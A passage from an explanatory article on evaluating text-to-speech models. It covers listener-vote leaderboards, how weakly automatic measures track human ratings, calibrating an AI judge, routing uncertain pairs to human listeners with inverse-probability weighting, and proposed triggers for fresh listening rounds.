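Other sites publish automatic measures alongside the votes. The hobby project tts-bench covers 99 models and reports scores for naturalness, word errors and voice similarity, but treats its blind votes as the ground truth. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), launched on September 30, focuses on open-source systems, multiple languages and voice cloning. That scope is a strong reason to automate, because every added language needs its own listeners, but it also creates more places where an automatic score can fail unnoticed.

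The case for keeping listeners' votes is fairly strong. *TTSDS2* compared 16 automatic measures, and only its own correlated above 0.50 with listeners' ratings for every kind of speech and every type of rating. Across 15 voices, CodeSOTA found almost no relationship between listeners' preferences and either word accuracy (0.13) or predicted naturalness (0.06). The sample was small and all the voices were already good, but developers most need help choosing between good voices.

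### Which pairs to send to people

CodeSOTA uses its small judge to rate new systems and plans to send uncertain or surprising comparisons to listeners. That only works if the judge's confidence matches how often clips actually win. When the judge gave a clip a 97% chance of winning, the clip won about 77% of the time. CodeSOTA corrected this overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of every prediction by 4.1, which turns 97% into 70% and 80% into 58%. The average gap between predicted and actual win rates fell from 22 to 6 points. The 6-point figure is probably too low, because CodeSOTA chose the divisor using the same votes.

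*Same Words, Different Judgments* tested a similar idea on spoken chatbot answers. People agreed with each other more when a model gave the two answers very different ratings. The paper suggests using two human raters when the model's ratings of a spoken pair differ by more than nine points out of 100, and three otherwise. This saves a third of the votes on the clearer pairs, or a sixth of all votes if half the pairs were clear. The raters judged content as well as sound, so the nine-point threshold may not suit a test of voice quality.

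In the same experiment, a single listener's rating matched the full panel's choice only about half the time for the pairs that the model rated most closely. Sending such a pair to one listener is little better than choosing at random, so the developer should either pay for several listeners or leave the pair out.

Sending people the difficult pairs also biases the win-rate estimate, which assumes a random sample. The developer can correct for this by recording each pair's chance of selection and weighting each vote by the inverse of that chance. If difficult pairs have a 50% chance of going to people and clear pairs have a 5% chance, each human vote on a difficult pair counts as two and each vote on a clear pair counts as 20. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to whole rankings, for leaderboards that choose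 their next comparison based on earlier votes.

### A rule for how much listening to keep

The numbers here are a reasonable starting point, not an experimental result, and a developer should adjust them after the first round.

The judge can label a training pair alone if it gives the same verdict whichever clip comes first and if, for that language, style and kind of generator, it agrees with listener panels about as often as a single listener does. Pairs that don't meet both conditions should go to three listeners or be left out of the training set. People should also label a random 5% of all pairs, because otherwise the judge's confident mistakes would go unnoticed.

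**Share of labels.** In a round of 10,000 training pairs, one listener each could judge 500 random pairs, and three listeners each could judge 500 uncertain pairs. People would then hear 10% of the pairs, at a cost of about $560. The share has to rise if discarding uncertain pairs would leave only obvious ones, because the generator wouldn't learn fine distinctions from those. Huang and colleagues had people judge about two-thirds of their video pairs because Gemini did so poorly on the close ones.

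Developers can use a judge to choose which internal versions deserve attention, but any new generator should still win a blind listening test before release. The test should use at least 500 pairs, or about 800 if the expected improvement is small. A first release in a new language needs its own test with native speakers. These tests cost little compared with training, so replacing them with a judge would not save much.

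Between releases, small checks can keep the judge up to date. At Character.ai, Bril assigns annotation tasks at random, so nobody has to judge the same video on ten different qualities. Several events should trigger a full listening round before the developer uses any more of the judge's labels:

- The judge's agreement with people on the random pairs falls by more than five points from one round to the next. With 500 pairs in each round, a smaller drop could be chance.
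- Someone changes the judge's model or prompt, including a provider that updates a model behind the same name.
- The generator gets a new architecture, codec or reward, or starts producing a language or style that the last test didn't cover.
- The judge reverses many more of its verdicts when the clips change places, which often means that the clips have become too close for it to tell apart.
- The judge's score keeps rising while listeners, or a measure that played no part in training, find no improvement.
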